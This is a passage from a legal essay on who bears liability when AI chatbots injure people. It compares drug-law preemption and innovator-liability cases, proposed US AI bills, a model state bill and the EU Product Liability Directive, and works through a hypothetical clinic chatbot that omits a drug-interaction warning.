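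Sharkey's "agency reference" model would limit these protections from liability by preempting only suits over risks that the regulator has already weighed. It would also give companies a reason to report new dangers, since the earlier review would not cover a danger they conceal. Reviews differ greatly in depth. Sharkey reports that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on full premarket approval of a device, but 20 on its quicker check that a device resembles an existing one.

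The Supreme Court has sometimes reasoned similarly. In *Durnell* it distinguished an earlier case in which farmers had sued over claims about a pesticide's effectiveness. Those suits could proceed because the agency, which reviews a pesticide's safety when it approves the label, had not reviewed its effectiveness. Sharkey's model might not have helped Dickson, since the FDA had specifically identified inaccurate readings and alerts as a risk of the device. The model would help someone injured by a general-purpose chatbot whose answers no regulator had examined.

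The wording of any federal AI law will therefore matter a great deal. President Trump's executive order seeks to challenge and preempt state AI regulations, but Kempe argues that it does not stop injury suits. The AI LEAD Act would preserve stronger state protections. A bill that copied the pesticide clause would preempt them, but it might protect deployers less than they expect, because a clause that bars states from adding to federal requirements has little effect until an agency sets some. A bill that banned state rules on AI outright could reach further, but a court would have to decide whether the ban covered damages suits as well as state statutes and regulations.

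### A clinic's chatbot under different federal rules

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. The clinic rents the underlying model and cannot retrain it. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks how much ibuprofen she can take for a sore knee. The chatbot tells her how much to take but does not mention that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. She follows the advice and goes to the hospital with internal bleeding. Her warfarin prescription was in the clinic's records, but the clinic had not connected the chatbot to those records or to software that checks for drug interactions.

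The clinic has no preemption defense because no federal rule applies. It cannot be at fault for failing to retrain a model it does not control, but it could have added an interaction check or told the chatbot to refer questions about combining drugs to a pharmacist. A jury would decide whether a careful clinic would have done so. If the clinic had taken these precautions and the error still got through, it might win under state negligence law, but not on preemption grounds.

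Suppose a federal agency has approved the chatbot and forbids clinics to change the model, its instructions or its warnings without permission. The clinic would then resemble PLIVA. *Mensing* would bar a claim that it should have added a warning, and *Bartlett* would probably bar a claim that it should have used a safer design. The patient could not argue instead that the clinic should have switched the chatbot off, because *Bartlett* rejected the argument that a manufacturer could comply by no longer selling its drug.

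She could still sue over anything that the rule left to the clinic. If the rule allowed a nurse to review answers before patients saw them, the clinic could have obeyed both federal and state law by assigning one. If the clinic had failed to install a corrected version that the agency had approved and required, she would have a claim like Fulgenzi's. A claim that the clinic should not have let patients on warfarin use the chatbot is harder to classify. The clinic might call this a partial version of the stop-selling argument, while the patient would say that it concerns an ordinary decision about which patients a tool suits.

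If a federal rule fixes the model but lets the clinic add warnings, the clinic resembles Wyeth. The design claim probably still fails, but the patient can argue that the clinic should have warned her not to rely on the chatbot when combining drugs. To escape that claim, the clinic would need clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the warning. The patient would also have to prove that a warning would have changed her behavior, which could be difficult if the clinic shows that she routinely ignored the notices on its website.

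The result could be different if Congress had added a clause like the one for pesticides. If the agency had reviewed the chatbot's warnings and decided that no warning about drug interactions was necessary, a state-law duty to add one would go beyond the federal requirement. *Durnell* suggests that a patient's warning claim would then fail, even though the clinic was free to add the warning.

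## The argument for holding the upstream developer liable

If the law excuses the clinic, the injured patient will seek compensation from the company that trained the model. The same happened in drug law. In Mensing, the Supreme Court excused the generic makers without deciding whether anyone else had to pay, and most courts that have since considered that question have ruled that the brand-name maker does not.

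### The gap after *Mensing*

Because generics filled three-quarters of prescriptions, *Mensing* barred failure-to-warn claims for most of the drugs patients took. Brand-name makers still had a reason to keep the shared label up to date, because their own customers could sue them under *Wyeth*. But brand-name makers often stop selling a drug once generic versions arrive. Justice Sotomayor's dissent cited studies finding that a third to a half of generic drugs no longer had a brand-name equivalent on the market. For those drugs, no manufacturer would be liable for an inadequate warning.

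Justice Sotomayor predicted that injured patients would go uncompensated and that safety monitoring would weaken. Generic makers would still have to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, but they would lose the financial incentive that lawsuits create to look for dangers and disclose them promptly. She also feared that patients who could afford brand-name drugs would avoid generics.

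The majority replied in a footnote that she was exaggerating. The FDA had told the Court that genuinely new information about drugs in long use "appears infrequently", since patents usually keep generics off the market for years. The facts of *Mensing* do not fit this reply well. Generic metoclopramide went on sale in 1985 and its strongest warning came 24 years later, though one drug does not show how common such delays are.

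Patients kept using generics, which make up about 90 percent of prescriptions according to the drug industry lawyers Behrens and Appel (2024) in *Why Courts Should Continue to Reject Innovator Liability Theories*. Sotomayor was right about compensation, as the cases below show. Her prediction about monitoring is harder to check, because a side effect that nobody investigates leaves little evidence.

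### Suing the brand-name maker

Some patients responded by suing the company that wrote the label. Holding a brand-name maker liable for injuries from a generic copy that carries its label is called innovator liability.

The theory is older than *Mensing*. *Prescription for Fairness* (Rostron, 2011) describes how patients could lose against both companies even before the Supreme Court ruled. The generic maker argued that the doctor had never read its label, while the brand-name maker argued that the patient had never taken its drug. In *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994), a federal appeals court accepted the brand-name maker's argument in a case about a death allegedly caused by a generic sedative. The court found no precedent for making a company pay for injuries from products whose production it did not control. It also thought liability would be "especially unfair" because generic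 makers benefit from the brand-name maker's statements by copying its labels.

In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), a California appeals court held that Wyeth, which made the brand-name drug Reglan, owed a duty of care to patients whose doctors foreseeably relied on its information, even if the pharmacist then supplied another company's generic. Elizabeth Conte, like Gladys Mensing, had developed tardive dyskinesia after taking generic metoclopramide. Her doctor had read Wyeth's information about Reglan during his training. The court ruled out liability for the generic makers because the doctor had not relied on anything they wrote, so only Wyeth could be liable.

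Rostron thought the court was right about Wyeth but wrong to release the generic makers. He proposed that the generic maker should pay first, because it had profited from the sale, and that the brand-name maker should pay only if the generic maker could not. Later that year, *Mensing* ruled out holding generic makers liable for most warning claims.

Alabama's Supreme Court accepted innovator liability in *Wyeth v. Weeks* (2014), but the state legislature soon overrode the decision by statute. The statute requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant designed, made, sold or leased the particular product that caused the injury, "and not a similar or equivalent product".

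California's Supreme Court adopted the theory in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), a suit on behalf of children who allegedly suffered brain injuries before birth because of the generic drug terbutaline. The court held that Novartis remained responsible for its earlier label even though it had already sold its rights to the brand-name version. Massachusetts's highest court took a middle position in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018), holding that brand-name makers are liable to generic patients for recklessly disregarding a risk of death or grave injury, but not for mere carelessness.

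Most courts have rejected innovator liability. Behrens and Appel count over 150 decisions against it. Ange's survey in *Am I My Competitor's Keeper?* (2019) found five states that accepted it and twenty that rejected it, but the five include Alabama. In *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), the plaintiff developed a severe lung condition after taking a generic antibiotic whose label, like the brand-name label, did not mention the risk. West Virginia's highest court held that the brand-name maker owed her no duty. *Mensing* barred a claim that the generic maker should have added the warning itself.

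The best argument for innovator liability is that the brand-name maker controls the label. *It Is Emphatically the Province and Duty of State Courts to Say* (Choi 2019) explains that the company "knows to a legal certainty" that generic makers will copy any mistake, so harm to their customers is foreseeable. The brand-name maker is also the only manufacturer that can strengthen the warning on its own. If it is liable only to its own customers, it has less reason to do so as its share of sales falls.

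The brand-name maker, however, earns nothing from the generic pills and may have lost most of its business to them. Behrens and Appel object that companies whose drugs account for about a tenth of prescriptions would bear all the liability for inadequate warnings. The Iowa Supreme Court cited this burden as one reason for rejecting the theory in *Huck v. Wyeth* (2014), and other critics fear that such liability would discourage drug development. The brand-name maker's ability to prevent the harm does not by itself justify making it insure its rivals' sales.

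### The FDA's attempt to close the gap

The FDA could have made generic makers liable again by giving them control over their labels. Its November 2013 proposal would have let them strengthen a warning through the same process Wyeth could have used. A generic label could then have differed from the brand-name label until the FDA decided what both should say.

Generic makers objected that the rule would expose them to lawsuits and raise prices. The FDA withdrew it in December 2018. Ange made a similar proposal the following year, arguing that generic makers should be able to update their labels independently and should be liable if they fail to. The company that controls the label would then also be liable for it. Innovator liability achieves this only by making one company liable for injuries from drugs that another company sold.

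### Why the developer is an easier target

An AI developer controls its model much as a brand-name drug maker controls its label, but it also profits when others use its product. When a clinic rents a model for a chatbot, the developer normally earns money each time a patient uses it, and can include the expected cost of injuries in its price. A brand-name maker earns nothing from generic sales, which is its best argument against liability for the injuries generic drugs cause. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also correct it for every customer at once, whereas a brand-name maker has to rely on generic makers to copy its new label.

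Contracts can undo this advantage by letting a developer collect the revenue while the clinic carries the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group published in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt, includes a finding that frontier developers routinely shift liability to deployers by contract. These deployers often have little ability to test the AI model or make it safe.

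The developer's control also has limits. If the patient did not tell the chatbot that she was taking warfarin, the developer could argue that its model gave a reasonable answer to an ordinary question about ibuprofen. The clinic had her prescription on file and chose not to give the chatbot access to it. A rule that made only the developer liable would give the clinic no reason to provide that access.

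### Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An early test of upstream liability came from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company's app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. Garcia also sued Google, partly on the theory that it made a component of the app. Under ordinary product liability law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective.

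In May 2025 the federal trial court refused to dismiss this claim because the plaintiff had alleged enough about Google's part in integrating its models into the app. The court also treated the chatbot as a product, at least where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

No court decided whether Google was liable. The companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, according to a January 2026 news report cited in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ruling is also a limited precedent for ordinary deployers, because Garcia alleged a close relationship between Google and the app's maker, while the developer of the clinic's model may have only rented out access. In that case, the patient would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

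### Negligence or product liability

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should rely mainly on negligence to hold foundation-model developers responsible. Product liability covers only products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially, so it doesn't cover injuries from a model that the developer uses internally or that someone steals. Negligence law applies in all these situations because it depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. It also lets a court consider a model's benefits to the public.

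An injured person may have difficulty proving her case because she has to show what the developer did wrong and that this failure caused her injury. If she claims the developer tested too little, she must show that more testing would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax such requirements. For example, some presume that a person would have followed a warning if the company had given one.

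He also proposes a new rule: when a model plainly malfunctions, the jury could infer carelessness from its behavior alone, without expert testimony about how the developer trained or tested it. This would help someone whose chatbot encouraged a delusion more than it would help the clinic's patient, because a jury might not regard an ordinary answer about ibuprofen as a malfunction.

Another gap in negligence law is that it usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the developer's duty to cases where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer. The clinic's patient does not need this extension because she suffered a physical injury.

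Ramakrishnan worries most that liability may discourage developers from studying their own models. Test results that reveal a danger can later help a plaintiff prove causation, and can support punitive damages if the developer released the model anyway. A brand-name drug maker must still test its product to get FDA approval. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI developers and concludes that the law urgently needs one. But depending on how Congress wrote it, such a regime could also create the binding federal requirements that a preemption defense needs.

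### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The model bill would apply product liability by declaring frontier AI models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. A developer could avoid liability only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that this alteration had caused the harm. Substantial alteration would not include routine fine-tuning, writing instructions for the model, connecting it to documents, or any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible.

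The clinic could still be liable. If the model was defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the injury would be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect the full amount from any one of them. That company would then have to recover the others' shares. A court would divide the cost based partly on who contributed to the defect and who had information about the model's risks. The bill would also void any contract that makes a deployer cover the developer's losses under the act.

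Unlike the model bill, the AI LEAD Act would let many deployers out of the suit if the developer can pay. The model bill protects the patient more, but a small clinic could have to pay the whole judgment first and then pursue a much larger company. The clinic could still argue that it did not cause the harm. If the AI model was not defective and the only failure was the missing connection to the patient's records, she would have to sue the clinic for negligence, which the bill would still allow.

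The bill also provides that compliance with federal rules does not by itself defeat liability. A state can adopt that principle for its own law, but it cannot override the Supremacy Clause. If a federal agency barred a developer from changing its model, the developer could still raise the preemption defense from *Mensing*.

### The European rule on components

European countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules that date from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if the company is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

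Under the directive's rule on components, a component's maker is liable only if the component made the finished product defective and went into it under the control of that product's manufacturer. Both manufacturers are then liable for the full loss. The component maker has a defense if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The developer of the clinic's model could use this defense if the chatbot failed only because the chatbot's designer had left out an interaction check.

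A clinic that uses another company's chatbot may not count as a manufacturer. The patient would then have to prove the clinic's carelessness under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made that easier, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to deployer. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

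### Freely released models

Giving away a model's weights raises the same problem as generic drugs. The developer may earn nothing from the clinic's use, just as a brand-name maker earns nothing from generic pills. The developer also cannot correct or recall copies already downloaded. The patient may struggle to prove which model produced the answer, since no developer's server recorded the conversation. Ramakrishnan notes that these difficulties could encourage developers to choose the riskier form of release, although a negligence rule would partly offset that by penalizing an unreasonable choice.

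Product liability may not apply to a model released for free. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release could count as commercial distribution if the developer had business reasons for it, but almost certainly not otherwise. He warns against stretching the law to cover every free release, because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who built an app on a free model could then be liable for a defect in the model.

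The European directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it, so the injured person still has someone to sue. This division is sensible because a company that downloads a model's weights can test and retrain the model, whereas a generic drug maker could not change its drug's molecule or label. Deployers of free models therefore have the weakest case for being excused from liability, even though the developers of those models may be the hardest to hold liable.

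### Who pays the clinic's patient

Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million and she can prove her case against every party the rule allows her to sue. The clinic can pay. Where both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, and the court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the developer and 40 percent to the clinic. The amounts below are what each company pays after any reimbursement between them.

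| Rule | Developer | Developer pays | Clinic pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic excused | Solvent | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Clinic excused | Unreachable | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Clinic liable alone | Solvent | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Clinic liable alone | Unreachable | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both liable | Solvent | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both liable | Unreachable | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
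| Clinic excused, with a backstop | Solvent | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Clinic excused, with a backstop | Unreachable | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the developer is solvent, the choice of rule affects only which company pays. But if the developer is unreachable and the law excuses the clinic outright, the patient gets nothing. Backstops like those in the AI LEAD Act and many innocent seller statutes prevent this by making the clinic pay when the developer cannot. Joint and several liability matters for the same reason. Without it, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient would receive $400,000 from the clinic and lose the rest.

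The table assumes that a solvent developer is also liable. For most patients injured by generic drugs, the brand-name maker could pay but owed them nothing. The clinic's patient would be in the same position if the law excused the clinic and a jury found nothing wrong with the model. A backstop that covers only insolvent or unreachable developers would not help her. She would need a separate claim against the clinic for its own carelessness in failing to connect the chatbot to her records.
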